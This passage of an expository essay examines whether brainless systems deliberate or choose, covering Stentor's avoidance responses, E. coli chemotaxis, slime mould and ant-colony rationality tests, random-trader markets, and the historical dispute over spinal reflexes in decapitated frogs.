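An attempt to repeat the experiment in 1967 failed, but it used a different species, one that tends to swim freely instead of staying anchored. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena returned to *S. roeselii* in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019). They released repeated pulses of tiny plastic beads near the mouths of several dozen anchored cells and filmed the responses, of which there were four:

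- bending away from the beads;
- changing the beat of the cilia, which pushes the beads away;
- contracting rapidly towards the anchored end;
- detaching and swimming off.

Individual cells varied widely, and many skipped a step. But the researchers found a hierarchy when they compared the order of responses across cells. Bending and changing the ciliary beat tended to come before contraction, and contraction before detachment. This order makes sense because a cell loses little by bending, while one that detaches has to find somewhere else to feed.

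The choice between contracting and detaching looked much like the toss of a fair coin. If each toss were fair and independent of the last, half of the cells that contracted would detach after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, and the average would be two contractions. A cell could follow this rule without counting its contractions.

This kind of randomness is hard to reconcile with accounts of what a decision is. Huang and colleagues accept that bacteria make decisions, but say that selecting at random is not enough, because the organism must evaluate its alternatives using information it has collected. *Stentor* may meet that condition when it moves from bending to contraction, since the beads have kept coming, but its random choice between contracting and detaching does not. A rational agent would have a reason to choose at random only if the two had equal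 expected utility, and nobody has shown that they do.

### Between automaton and thinker

Philosophers disagree about how to describe organisms like these. In *Natural Agency*, Fulda (2017) argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata but lack a thinker's open-ended ability to respond to reasons. He therefore rejects the usual view that an agent must be able to think, which would force us to class bacteria as one or the other. He defines agency instead as an organism's overall capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that its surroundings offer. On this definition, agency comes in degrees, and bacteria have a simple form of it.

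As this position holds, *E. coli* lacks an open-ended response to reasons, since nothing in its pathway could represent a reason. But its adaptiveness doesn't show that it is more than a machine, because machines with integral control can also return to a set level. Fulda's definition concerns the behaviour of the whole organism, so he could accept every detail of the pathway. But it is hard to say what calling the cell an agent adds. Fulda's later paper, *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, says that a naturalistic account must show that agency is indispensable to explanation, and explaining a single run seems to require only the receptors, the enzymes and the motor.

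### Deliberation as symmetry breaking

In a draft paper, *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond (2023) makes the bolder claim that organisms without nervous systems could deliberate. He argues that pursuing a goal is not enough for agency. Natural selection may have fixed in advance how an organism responds to each stimulus, in which case the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does. On his account, agency begins when an organism's inherited goals conflict and don't settle what it should do.

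A later version of *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* illustrates this with a grazing gazelle approached by a lion. One inherited mechanism favours eating, another favours flight, and natural selection may not have fixed how close this lion can come before this gazelle should run. Desmond compares the gazelle's response to the cooling of a magnet. Hot iron has no preferred direction of magnetisation. As it cools, each region settles on one direction, although the laws of physics favour none. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. The gazelle likewise breaks the symmetry between its goals when it runs or goes on eating.

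By "weighing" goals, Desmond means only that several mechanisms are active to different degrees and the most active one prevails. A bacterium could therefore deliberate in his sense without comparing the outcomes of any options, whereas the person with the umbrella does compare them. He would even deny that she deliberates when she compares 5 with 4, because he thinks that once she has her utilities and a rule for using them, the rest is calculation.

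Desmond leaves open whether *E. coli* deliberates. He points out that the bacterium can receive conflicting signals. Aspartate attracts it and some metal ions repel it through one type of receptor, while serine attracts it and leucine repels it through another. When signals conflict, bacteria sometimes pause. How strongly a chemical attracts them is also a poor guide to how much it helps them grow. He concludes that chemotaxis would be deliberation if nothing but an individual cell's particular circumstances could explain how it resolves such conflicts, a question he leaves to future experiments.

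The mechanism makes this unlikely. Suppose that a rise in aspartate alone would lower CheA's activity by 0.10, and a simultaneous rise in metal ions would raise it by 0.10. Both act on the same CheA, so their effects approximately cancel. Activity stays at its set level, and the cell tumbles at its usual rate. The pathway already produces a response to a tie, so the cell has no symmetry left to break. Chance determines exactly when the next tumble comes, but Desmond himself says that a choice without decisive sensory input is noise, not deliberation. The same restriction excludes *Stentor*'s coin toss, although two equally likely responses are about as close to a literal symmetry as possible.

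Desmond could reply that receptor clusters differ between cells, and Huang and colleagues report that cells with different numbers of each receptor make different choices. This explains why two cells respond differently to the same mixture, but it doesn't show that either of them weighs anything. In the 2021 experiments, Mattingly and colleagues found that individual cells' responses had the same basic shape and differed mainly in strength and timing. But they tested only one attractant, so an experiment with conflicting signals could give a different result. The pauses also need explaining, though we can't tell from a pause alone what ends it.

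More generally, he argues that no set of commands could settle in advance what an organism does when its information is incomplete and unreliable. He cites a proof that decision problems of this kind are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them all. But the proof concerns whether an algorithm can always determine that a good enough plan exists. An organism could still follow a simple plan that works fairly well. A short equation describes how *E. coli* responds, even though its information is extremely unreliable.

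### The four questions

In *E. coli*, the amount of phosphate on CheY sets the probability of a tumble, but whether the cell tumbles at any given moment is random. The cell compares conditions at two moments rather than comparing possible movements. It never has two directions to choose between, and it replaces a bad one at random, though one could say that it tests each direction by swimming in it and then keeps or abandons it, much as natural selection tests variants. In Sourbut's terms, this is a reaction that the cell repeats about once a second. In *Stentor*, the history of irritation influences which response comes next. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a review, accepts the evidence for sequential logic in these responses but says that the mechanisms behind such behaviour in single cells are mostly still unclear. The recorded behaviour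 doesn't require a comparison of options, though there may be one that nobody has found.

Both cells track the consequences of their actions only through feedback after they act. *E. coli* continues a run if the concentration has been rising, and *Stentor* tries something else if the beads keep coming. This feedback can be misleading. *E. coli* cannot use methyl-aspartate as food, yet the cells in the 2021 experiments swam up gradients of it. As with the thermostat wired to a cooler, the signal that normally accompanies a good result occurred without that result.

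The receptors and CheA respond to methyl-aspartate even in a cell stuck to glass. But only a swimming cell can climb a gradient, because its own movement produces the changes in concentration that its receptors detect. The cell's parts select between running and tumbling, and this brings the whole cell to the food even though no part represents where the food is. *Stentor* also acts as a whole when it contracts or swims away, but we can't say which of its parts make the selection without knowing the mechanism.

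*E. coli* changes its own rule if we treat its receptors as part of its organisation. Methylation of the receptors alters how strongly CheA responds to a given concentration, and unlike wear on a thermostat's contacts, this change is regulated by the cell's own enzymes. If we instead treat methylation as temporary state, the rule stays the same, because one equation covers every level of methylation. The case for self-modification is stronger when the cell changes how many receptors of each type it has, which Huang and colleagues say it does in response to other bacteria. This can alter which chemicals most influence its movement. *Stentor* can also learn to ignore a harmless mechanical disturbance, and the review links this learning to distinct changes in the cell's state. Neither cell needs to predict the effects of changes to itself.

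## Slime moulds, ant colonies and random traders tested for rational choice

An agent that gives every option a fixed value and always picks the highest will never show certain patterns of choice, whatever the values are. Researchers can test a system for rationality without looking inside it, by offering it different sets of options and watching for those patterns. Biologists have run such tests on slime moulds and ants. Economists have asked a related question about markets whose traders bid at random.

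### Transitivity and irrelevant alternatives

Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Fixed values guarantee this, because if A is worth more than B and B more than C, then A is worth more than C. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C, and would then have C again but three pennies less.

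Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the preference between A and B stay the same whether or not C is available. A diner who prefers fish to beef shouldn't switch to beef on hearing that there is also chicken. When researchers test many individuals, the ratio of A's share to B's share should stay the same when C is added. Suppose 100 individuals choose as follows.

| | A | B | C |
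|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B available | 50 | 50 | – |
| C added, IIA satisfied | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| C added, IIA violated | 70 | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, few individuals choose C, but adding it moves many from B to A. This decoy effect also violates a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option should never increase the share choosing an existing one.

### A slime mould and a decoy

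*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that lives on forest floors. In its feeding stage, the plasmodium, it is a single cell with millions of nuclei. It can spread over 900 square centimetres and crawl at up to 5 centimetres an hour, according to Reid (2023) in *Thoughts from the forest floor*. It feeds on bacteria and yeasts and avoids bright light, which damages it.

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered plasmodia foods that differed in both oatmeal content and lighting. The plasmodia ranked the foods in a consistent order, so their preferences were transitive, but those preferences violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, plasmodia chose a 3% oatmeal food in the dark and a 5% food under bright light equally often. When the experimenters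 added a 1% food in the dark, few plasmodia chose it, but about 80% went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the effect in starved plasmodia.

Latty and Beekman infer that the slime mould values each food by comparing it with the others present. Such comparison could produce the effect through a simple scoring rule. Each food gains a point for every rival it beats on oatmeal or on darkness, and loses a point for every rival that beats it.

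| Food | Score with two foods | Score with three foods |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, dark | 0 | 1 |
| 5%, lit | 0 | 0 |
| 1%, dark | – | −1 |

The first two foods tie because each is better on one attribute. The 3% food then gains a point because it beats the third food on oatmeal and equals it on darkness. The 5% food gains nothing because it beats the third food on oatmeal but loses on darkness. Nobody has shown that the slime mould follows this rule, but any rule of this kind can let an unattractive option affect the choice between the other two.

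Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that a decoy effect can also arise without any comparison of values, because an extra option can change an animal's bodily state and so its preferences. This might apply to *Physarum*, because a plasmodium typically touches all the foods before choosing one. A starved cell that has sampled three foods may be a little less hungry than one that has sampled two, and so less likely to tolerate light for a richer meal. Measuring how much each cell had absorbed before it chose would help to separate the explanations.

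Violations also need not be mistakes. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal which maximises its rate of food gain can violate both transitivity and IIA. The options it has now are evidence about what it will find next, so a poor option can change what it should do about the good ones. For a slime mould, a third patch of food might indicate that dark food is common nearby. The test detects inconsistent choices, but showing that they left the chooser worse off requires a further argument.

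### The two-armed bandit

The slime mould did better when it had to collect information over time. In *Decision-making without a brain* (2016), Reid, MacDonald and colleagues gave it a version of the two-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces two slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide how long to try both before settling on one.

Reid and colleagues replaced the machines with two arms of agar, each 31 millimetres long, on either side of a starting block. Some of the one-millimetre sites along each arm contained oats and the rest were blank. The first site on each arm always had food, so that the cell would begin exploring both. A camera photographed the cells every ten minutes for up to 48 hours, and the arm whose end a cell reached first counted as its choice.

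The researchers compared arms with 4 and 8 food sites, 8 and 16, and 11 and 16, spaced either evenly or randomly. In the hardest version, both arms had eight food sites, but the concentrations varied from 1% to 8% and one arm held twice as much oat in total. In every version with unequal arms, the cells finished the better arm first significantly more often than chance. They explored about seven sites before committing to an arm when the food was evenly spaced, and about eleven or twelve when it was random. In many of the random layouts, the poorer arm had more food near the start, so a cell that followed its first find would often have chosen the poorer arm.

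Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules with the recorded movements. The best fit was a rule they call Relative Successes:

P(next move is to the right) = A_R / (A_L + A_R)

Here A_R is one more than the number of food sites found so far on the right, and A_L is the same for the left. A cell that has found three food sites on the right and one on the left moves right with probability 4/6, or about 67%. A rule in which the cell follows food at the next site fitted much worse, which suggests that the cells were responding to past finds and not just moving towards nearby food.

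The rule's obvious defect is that it ignores blank sites. Suppose a cell has found food at both of the two sites it tried on the right, and at four of the twenty it tried on the left. Food is five times as dense on the right, yet the cell moves right with a probability of only 3/8. Even so, in simulations the rule performed well compared with the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for problems of this kind, which requires calculating expected future rewards. Reid and colleagues attribute the rule's efficiency to evolution rather than practice, because they tested each cell only once.

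The trials with equal arms are harder to interpret. Reid and colleagues report that the cells explored both arms equally and made no choice, but they plot the average gap between the arms, which could also be near zero if some cells went left and others right. Relative Successes would tend to produce such a split, because a cell that makes a run of early moves in one direction finds more food there, which makes further moves in that direction more likely.

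Stray influences can also bias experiments like this. A replication with over 1,600 plasmodia found no general preference for left or right when nothing else differed, but strong magnetic fields and vibration could create one. Reid and colleagues randomised which side had the better arm to guard against a fixed bias.

### Choosing by regrowing

A slime mould's body consists of many small regions that contract and relax rhythmically, none of which keeps a record of the food sites. A region that touches food pulses faster and becomes softer, so the fluid inside the cell flows towards it. Light has the opposite effect, stiffening the region so that less fluid enters. Each region also shifts its neighbours' rhythm towards its own, so food at one edge can alter the flow far away.

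The fluid travels through tubes, which thicken when they carry a lot of it and wither when they carry little. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) compare the network to an electrical circuit. The flow along each tube is proportional to D/L, where D is the tube's conductivity and L is its length. Suppose two tubes connect the same two points, one is twice as long as the other, and, for simplicity, each tube's conductivity keeps changing to match the flow it last carried.

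| Round | Flow in short tube | Flow in long tube | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 8 to 1 |

In 2000, Nakagaki and colleagues spread a slime mould plasmodium through a maze with food at two points. The longer tubes soon carried almost nothing, and over time the plasmodium withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until a single tube traced the shortest path. Solé and colleagues stress that the organism doesn't compute this solution in any representational sense. The maze walls limit where the tubes can run, and growth and flow within those limits produce the path.

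A plasmodium can choose a food source only by moving its body there. In *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes*, Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2025) filmed this kind of choice in 32 starved plasmodia. They confined the plasmodia in dark patches shaped as hexagons, squares, triangles, zigzags and stars, surrounded by blue light. For about an hour and a half, each cell pushed small protrusions into the light almost everywhere along the boundary and pulled most of them back. It then moved much of its mass out along one of the shape's longest axes.

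In one hexagon that the researchers analysed closely, the waves of contraction kept changing direction at first. A large protrusion grew at 90 degrees and then retracted. About 20 minutes before the escape, the waves steadied at around 150 degrees, and the cell left through a protrusion at 160 degrees. Schick and colleagues conclude that the cell had settled into the pattern of contraction that transports fluid most efficiently. The experiment explains how the cell commits to an exit, but it doesn't show that the cell picks the better of two outcomes, because there was no food in the dish to make one exit more rewarding than another.

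Unlike *E. coli*, a plasmodium tries several directions at once by putting out protrusions. The flow inside it strengthens some at the expense of others, and the rest of the body follows. By Sourbut's definition, this counts as deliberation, as does natural selection. The slime mould doesn't need to predict what each option will bring because part of its body is already there.

*Physarum* can anticipate some events. When researchers exposed plasmodia to three bouts of cold, dry air at regular intervals, the plasmodia slowed down when a fourth was due, even though it never came. Like the clock in cyanobacteria, this ability is not a world model.

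### Ants that never compare nests

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies in cavities such as hollow acorns. When a colony loses its nest, scouts look for another. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave colonies and isolated ants a difficult choice between nests that differed on two attributes, with and without a decoy. The isolated ants showed a decoy effect, but the colonies did not. A later study, *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, adds that having many options impairs the choices of single ants but not those of colonies.

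The colony chooses a site through recruitment. A scout that accepts a site goes back and leads a nestmate to it, and the nestmate may then recruit others. Once the number of ants at the site reaches a threshold called the quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, which is much faster. The colony moves to whichever site reaches the quorum first.

*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) used mathematical models to show that an ant colony can choose a nest without scouts comparing sites, which biologists once thought necessary. Under the rule, each ant has its own threshold of quality. It recruits other ants to a site that exceeds the threshold and otherwise keeps searching.

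Together, the ants' individual decisions produce a comparison between nests. Suppose ten scouts find a good nest, which 80% of ants would accept, and ten others find a poor nest, which 40% would accept. Each ant that accepts a nest then leads one nestmate there per round, and the nestmate applies its own threshold.

| Ants in favour | Good nest | Poor nest |
|---|---|---|
| After the scouts' visits | 8 | 4 |
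| After one round of recruitment | 14.4 | 5.6 |
| After two rounds | 25.9 | 7.8 |

With a quorum of 20, the colony picks the good nest after two rounds, though no ant in the example has seen both.

*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports a direct test of whether ant colonies need individuals to compare nests. The experimenters fitted ants with radio tags and used automatic doors to keep any ant that had visited one nest out of the other. The colonies still moved quickly and accurately to the better nest. The models had shown only that colonies might be able to do this.

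Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, distinguish two ways of choosing by how long they should take. Choosing between two options should take longer than accepting one if the chooser compares them directly, but not if it assesses them in parallel and acts on whichever first meets its criterion. The acorn-ant study cites a related finding that single ants take longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are dissimilar, while colonies take less time. This fits direct comparison by single ants and parallel assessment by colonies.

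However, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that single ants did better than colonies when the difference between the options was easy to perceive. A plausible reason is that recruitment amplifies early choices, including a few mistaken acceptances of the worse nest. When the difference is obvious, an ant that has seen both nests has little to gain from other ants' choices.

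### Buyers and sellers who act at random

The economist Gary Becker took the argument further in 1962 by removing the choosers' preferences. Suppose consumers each have $12 to spend on two goods and pick at random among the combinations that use up the whole budget. On average they spend half their money on the first good, so they buy 3 units when the price is $2 and 2 units when it is $3. Demand falls as the price rises, as economic theory predicts, even though nobody is trying to get value for money.

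An individual in this crowd might buy one unit at $2 and four at $3. But the averages exactly match the purchases of a single rational consumer who maximises the product of the two goods' quantities, and so always spends half the budget on each. An economist who saw only the averages could therefore attribute to the crowd consistent preferences that none of its members has. The consistency comes from the budget, because a higher price removes some of the combinations people could afford before.

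In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested a similar idea in a simulated market. Each buyer had a value for the item and each seller a cost. Traders called out random prices, and a sale took place whenever a bid met an offer. One group could name any price in the permitted range, while in the other, buyers could not bid above their value and sellers could not ask less than their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible.

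Efficiency was close to 100% with this constraint and lower without it. For example, suppose three buyers value the item at 100, 80 and 40, and three sellers have costs of 20, 50 and 90. The total gain is largest when only the first two buyers and the first two sellers trade, which produces 180 − 70 = 110. Without the constraint, all six may trade, which reduces the total gain to 220 − 160 = 60, an efficiency of 55%.

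The constraint forbids every sale that loses money, but it doesn't guarantee the best result. The buyer at 40 could still buy from the seller at 20, leaving others to trade at a smaller gain. The auction makes this unlikely, because she can't bid above 40 and the other two buyers can easily outbid her. Gode and Sunder concluded that the market's efficiency comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' intelligence, motives or learning.

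That conclusion depends on structural details. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the results and finds that they rely on an overlooked rule that cancels all standing bids and offers after each sale, so that everyone draws a new price. The constraint also supplies some of the rationality the traders are supposed to lack. Enforcing a rule against buying at a loss requires comparing the price with the item's value to the buyer. Real buyers often carry more money than an item is worth to them, so their budgets alone would not prevent such a loss.

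Gode and Sunder also reported that prices moved towards the level at which supply equals demand. The computer scientist Dave Cliff replied in 1997 that this happens only in special markets, chiefly those where the supply and demand curves are close to mirror images. Suppose there are five sellers with costs of 50 and three buyers with values of 100. Competition between the sellers should bring the price down to about 50, but random traders will agree on prices scattered between 50 and 100. Every sale still produces a gain of 50, so the market can be perfectly efficient even though the price is wrong. Prices did converge when Cliff used traders that learned a little, raising or lowering their profit margins in response to recent bids, offers and sales.

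### Where the consistency comes from

The ant colony is the clearest case of a group that passes a rationality test its individual members fail. The colony is consistent partly because an ant that knows of only one nest has nothing to compare it with, so a decoy can't change her opinion of it. In the random market, the consistency comes from a limit that the experimenters imposed, and disappears when they remove the limit.

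It is less clear why the slime mould fails where the colony succeeds. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* treats such failures as a possible result of positive feedback, in which an option's small lead helps it gain a larger one. Positive feedback can't be the whole explanation, because ants also rely on it when they recruit. One conjecture is that the difference lies in how the options affect each other. Every region of a plasmodium is physically connected to the others, so a third food source can alter the flow towards the first two, whereas a third nest affects the other nests only by occupying scouts. The finding about colonies also covers only some kinds of choice.

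In all three systems, contact with the options makes the selection depend on their consequences. Plasmodia touch the food, scouts inspect the nests, and forbidden trades don't take place. The random traders have no memory, so they never change their rule. Cliff's traders adjust their profit margins, but by a fixed formula.

The slime mould is a better candidate for self-modification, because its tubes both record past flows and direct the next one. Its responses can also change with experience. Reid describes plasmodia that had to cross a bridge containing quinine, a bitter substance, to reach food. Over five days they became less reluctant to cross, but they still avoided caffeine, so tiredness or general insensitivity does not explain the change. Experiments with salt have given conflicting results. One group found that exposed plasmodia took up the salt and grew used to it, while another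 found that repeated exposure made them more likely to avoid it.

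## The frog's spinal cord and the first dispute over brainless action

A frog that has lost its brain can still wipe acid off its skin. In 1853, the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on beheaded frogs that started a half-century dispute over whether an action that looks chosen requires a mind.

Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, gives the procedure from physiology textbooks of the period. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain, leaves its spinal cord largely intact and hangs the animal from a hook. He touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid, and the frog wipes the spot with one foot. He then washes off the acid, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with its other foot, or rubs its thigh against a surface within reach, instead of waving the stump about.

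Physiologists could already explain the first wipe. In Marshall Hall's account of the reflex, a stimulus sends a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord, which sends one back to the muscles without involving the will. The switch to the other foot was harder to explain, because the frog reached the same end by different means.

### A mind in the cord, or a mechanism

Pflüger inferred that the spinal cord is conscious in its own right. In *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), the biologist T. H. Huxley quotes him as arguing that a kitten with a divided cord therefore has two souls, one that cries, bites and scratches with the front half of the body and another that feels and wills in the back half.

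The philosopher Rudolph Lotze soon replied that the frog's movements look intelligent because experience had trained a mechanism into its nervous system before the experimenter removed the brain. The reply can also extend to mechanisms that the frog never had to learn. Huxley's lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) describes a frog without the front part of its brain that croaks whenever, and only when, someone strokes a certain part of its back. Huxley regards this mechanism as innate, and compares a song that a person has learned to the tune in a musical box.

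If the cord only replays trained movements, it should fail when a problem calls for a movement the frog has never practised. But if it has a mind that wants to escape harm, it should cope with new problems and with dangers other than acid.

Lotze's version has trouble explaining how the frog responds to new problems. When an experimenter held the irritated leg at a right angle to the frog's body, the other leg gradually rose to a matching position and rubbed off the acid. Huxley called this "an entirely new case", since frogs don't normally hold their legs that way. But an innate mechanism could still explain it if the mechanism is general enough, just as a pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before.

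Pflüger's version has trouble explaining the effects of slow heat. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that an intact frog tries to escape from gradually heated water, while a brainless frog stays put until it dies. Pflüger's main British ally, the critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, pointed out that Goltz's frog still responded to acid, so perhaps the heat had dulled only its sense of temperature. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* replies to Lewes that gradual heating is a very slight stimulus, whereas even dilute sulphuric acid is a strong one. It adds that in the later stages of heating the frogs responded less to chemicals too. The result fits a mechanism that responds to the strength of a stimulus and has no information about where the heating will lead.

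### What the cord can do alone

Early reports often described frogs simply as "decapitated", without specifying which parts of the brain the experimenter had destroyed. Later experiments established that the frog's abilities depend heavily on which parts are destroyed.

| What remains | What the frog can do |
|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Wipes off acid and changes legs, but can't turn over or breathe |
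| Cord and medulla (the lowest part of the brain) | Also breathes and turns over when placed on its back |
| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Also jumps, swims and keeps its balance, but only when something provokes it |

Goltz reported that a frog swam up into an inverted jar, went back down to get out from under it, and then rose to the surface. This is much more impressive than wiping, but it isn't evidence about the cord alone, since a frog with only its spinal cord can't even turn over. The change of legs is evidence about the cord alone, because William Rutherford reported in 1871 that it still happened when he cut the cord below the medulla.

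Klein notes that physiologists readily agreed on such facts once they could replicate the experiments, but continued to disagree about consciousness. In the 1874 lecture, Huxley based his argument on people with spinal injuries. A man whose spinal cord is severed feels nothing when someone tickles his feet, yet his legs draw up. Huxley reasoned that if a man's cord isn't conscious, a frog's probably isn't either. He admitted that logic couldn't refute someone who claimed that the severed cord had a separate consciousness with no way of reporting it, but he saw no reason to believe in one.

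Lewes thought that this kind of scepticism would spread. He expected to find in a brainless frog any behaviour that one accepts as a sign of will. One would then have to either grant the frog a will or stop treating behaviour as evidence of will in intact animals. Huxley took the second option. He held that consciousness accompanies the body's workings without affecting them, like the steam whistle on a locomotive. By the end of the century most physiologists sided with the mechanists. Klein attributes this to the success of research aimed at finding reflexes rather than to any decisive experiment.

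Whether a frog's spinal cord feels anything is a separate question from whether it deliberates, since it might be conscious and still react without comparing options, or compare them without being conscious. Huxley claimed that a reasoning frog could not have acted more purposively than the one that changed legs, but a reasoning frog could have moved away from the irritation. Lewes himself observed that a frog with only its cord and medulla never hops or crawls away, however long the irritation continues, so it lacks an option that is open to an intact frog and would often be better.

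The change of legs doesn't require a comparison either. Acid on the left thigh may excite the left leg's circuits strongly and the right leg's more weakly. If the left leg can't remove the acid, the excitation would build up until the right leg moves too. This is only a conjecture, but it fits Huxley's remark that the frog uses the second leg "by and by". *Stentor* also tries something else when an irritation persists, and neither behaviour requires predicting which response will work.

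### Aiming at a limb that moves

Spreading excitation less easily explains the frog's ability to reach a leg in an unusual position. Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) studied this ability in frogs whose brains could no longer influence their spinal cords. They stimulated the skin near the end of a forelimb, electrically or with a chemical, and recorded how the hind leg wiped the spot. Some frogs rested on a flat surface and others hung in the air.

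The wipe had two stages. The hind leg first moved to an intermediate posture, which was the same wherever the forelimb was. It then straightened at every joint except the hip, whose angle depended on the forelimb's position. When the experimenters stimulated the back instead, the final postures followed the same pattern but the intermediate ones differed.

A spot on the forelimb changes its place in space whenever the forelimb moves, so the location of the irritated skin isn't enough to aim the wipe. The cord must combine it with information about the limb's position. An invented frog in two dimensions gives an idea of how much calculation this takes. Its shoulder is 3 centimetres in front of its hip, its forelimb is a straight rod 2 centimetres long with acid at the tip, and its hind leg is long enough to reach. Measuring both angles from the line of the body, the hip must turn to

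hip angle = arctan( 2 sin θ / (3 + 2 cos θ) ),

where θ is the angle of the forelimb.

| Forelimb angle | Hip angle needed | 0.38 × forelimb angle |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 11.9° | 11.4° |
| 60° | 23.4° | 22.8° |
| 90° | 33.7° | 34.2° |

The last column is never off by more than a degree, so a nerve pathway that turned the hip in proportion to the forelimb's angle would aim well over this range without doing any trigonometry. A real frog has more joints and moves in three dimensions, so its cord needs a more complicated relation. But the calculation is of the same kind. Each combination of skin location and limb position leads to a movement, with no need to consider other movements.

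Fukson and colleagues discuss a further simplification, in which the nervous system specifies a posture instead of a path. Muscles act somewhat like springs, so if the cord changes the posture at which their pulls balance, the leg moves towards that posture without a separate command for each moment of the movement. The researchers also found that the hip angle varied when a frog wiped repeatedly. This may help the frog, since a leg that misses the spot on one wipe could hit it on the next.

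The cord has information about where the limb is now, and some facts about the frog's proportions are built into its connections. This doesn't amount to a world model, because accurate aim doesn't require any information about what would happen if the leg did something else.

The cord can also select between different kinds of movement. In turtles with severed cords, the hind leg performs one of three scratches, depending on where an experimenter touches the turtle. *Three forms of the scratch reflex in the spinal turtle* reports that the knee straightens at a different point in each. In a rostral scratch, aimed towards the front of the body, it straightens when the hip is forward; in a pocket scratch, while the hip is moving back; and in a caudal scratch, aimed towards the rear, when the hip is already back. The cord therefore changes the timing of the joints as well as the direction of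 the leg. Only a narrow zone of skin separates the regions for neighbouring scratches, so touching a slightly different spot can produce a different scratch.

### Learning after the cut

Lotze assumed that the cord's movements came from training before the operation. Later experiments found that a nerve cord can also learn after the brain is removed. In 1962, the zoologist Adrian Horridge used pairs of headless insects, including cockroaches. An insect's nerve cord runs along the underside of its body. Whenever the first insect's leg dropped below a set height, both insects received a shock, so the second insect's shocks did not depend on the position of its own leg.

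Horridge then tested the insects separately, so that each received a shock only when its own leg dropped. Those that had been first in their pairs received fewer shocks, because they kept their legs up more. If shocks merely made an insect's legs tense, both groups should have done equally well. The difference must have come from the relation between leg position and shock.

Lavaud and colleagues (2024) used the same design on mice with severed spinal cords. Within about ten minutes, mice whose leg position triggered the shocks were holding the leg up, while their partners were not. The experimenters reversed the roles a day later, but the mice that had learned first still held their legs up, so their spinal cords had retained the response.

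Two classes of inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, had different roles. Neurons on the dorsal (back) side of the cord, identified by the gene *Ptf1a*, were necessary for learning. They regulate incoming signals, making the cue about limb position stand out. Renshaw cells, on the ventral (belly) side, were necessary for the mice to show the learned response later, but interfering with these cells left the original learning intact.

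These results partly support both sides. Lotze was right that a nervous system can store a movement as a mechanism, but wrong if he thought that an intact brain had to acquire it first. Pflüger was right that the cord is more than a fixed relay between skin and muscle, though its ability to learn doesn't establish that it has a mind or compares outcomes. If each shock strengthens whatever signal raises the leg from its present position, the leg will come to stay up even though nothing in the cord represents the alternative of letting it fall. The evidence favours the view that the cord selects its responses by a mechanism, but one far more flexible than a stock of practised movements.

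### Whether the cord or the frog acts

In the wiping reflex, the movement depends on where the skin is irritated and how the limbs are positioned. The cord gets feedback on the result, because a failed wipe leaves the acid on the skin. Learning also lets past results change later responses. The cord can still fail to avoid harm when a stimulus is too weak to trigger a response, as in the slowly heated water.

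It is harder to say what performs the wipe. The experimenter has destroyed or disconnected the brain, and the cord selects the movement but can't remove acid without skin, nerves, muscles and a leg. Huxley reported that a frog's legs, cut from the body but still connected to their segment of the cord, withdraw from an irritant. So the smallest thing that performs such a movement is larger than the cord but much smaller than the frog.

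Another of Lewes's experiments makes it hard to attribute every such movement to the whole animal. He cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down the back and left its brain intact. When he irritated the front of the body, the front legs crawled and dragged the hind legs along. When he irritated the hind legs, they made crawling movements while the front legs lay still, and the frog stayed in place. Lewes concluded that each segment has its own centre of volition, but a segment could select its own movements without having a will.

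In *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877), Lewes also warned against assigning a function of the whole organism to a single organ. His warning applies to the cord as much as to the brain. The wipe matters because it protects the frog, and the cord's circuits exist because frogs with them survived and reproduced. By Bechtel and Bich's standard, the norm therefore belongs to the frog even when selection of the movement takes place in the cord. The philosopher Tyler Burge would go further, since he holds that only whole organisms act.

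The isolated cord changes its own rule, at least if that rule is the relation between leg position and muscle activity. Before training, a mouse's leg drops and stays down until a shock arrives, and afterwards the cord keeps the leg raised. The experimenter times the shocks, but the cord's own neurons make and preserve the change. Unlike a thermostat, a spinal cord can acquire a new response without anyone adjusting its parts and without a brain to foresee the benefit.

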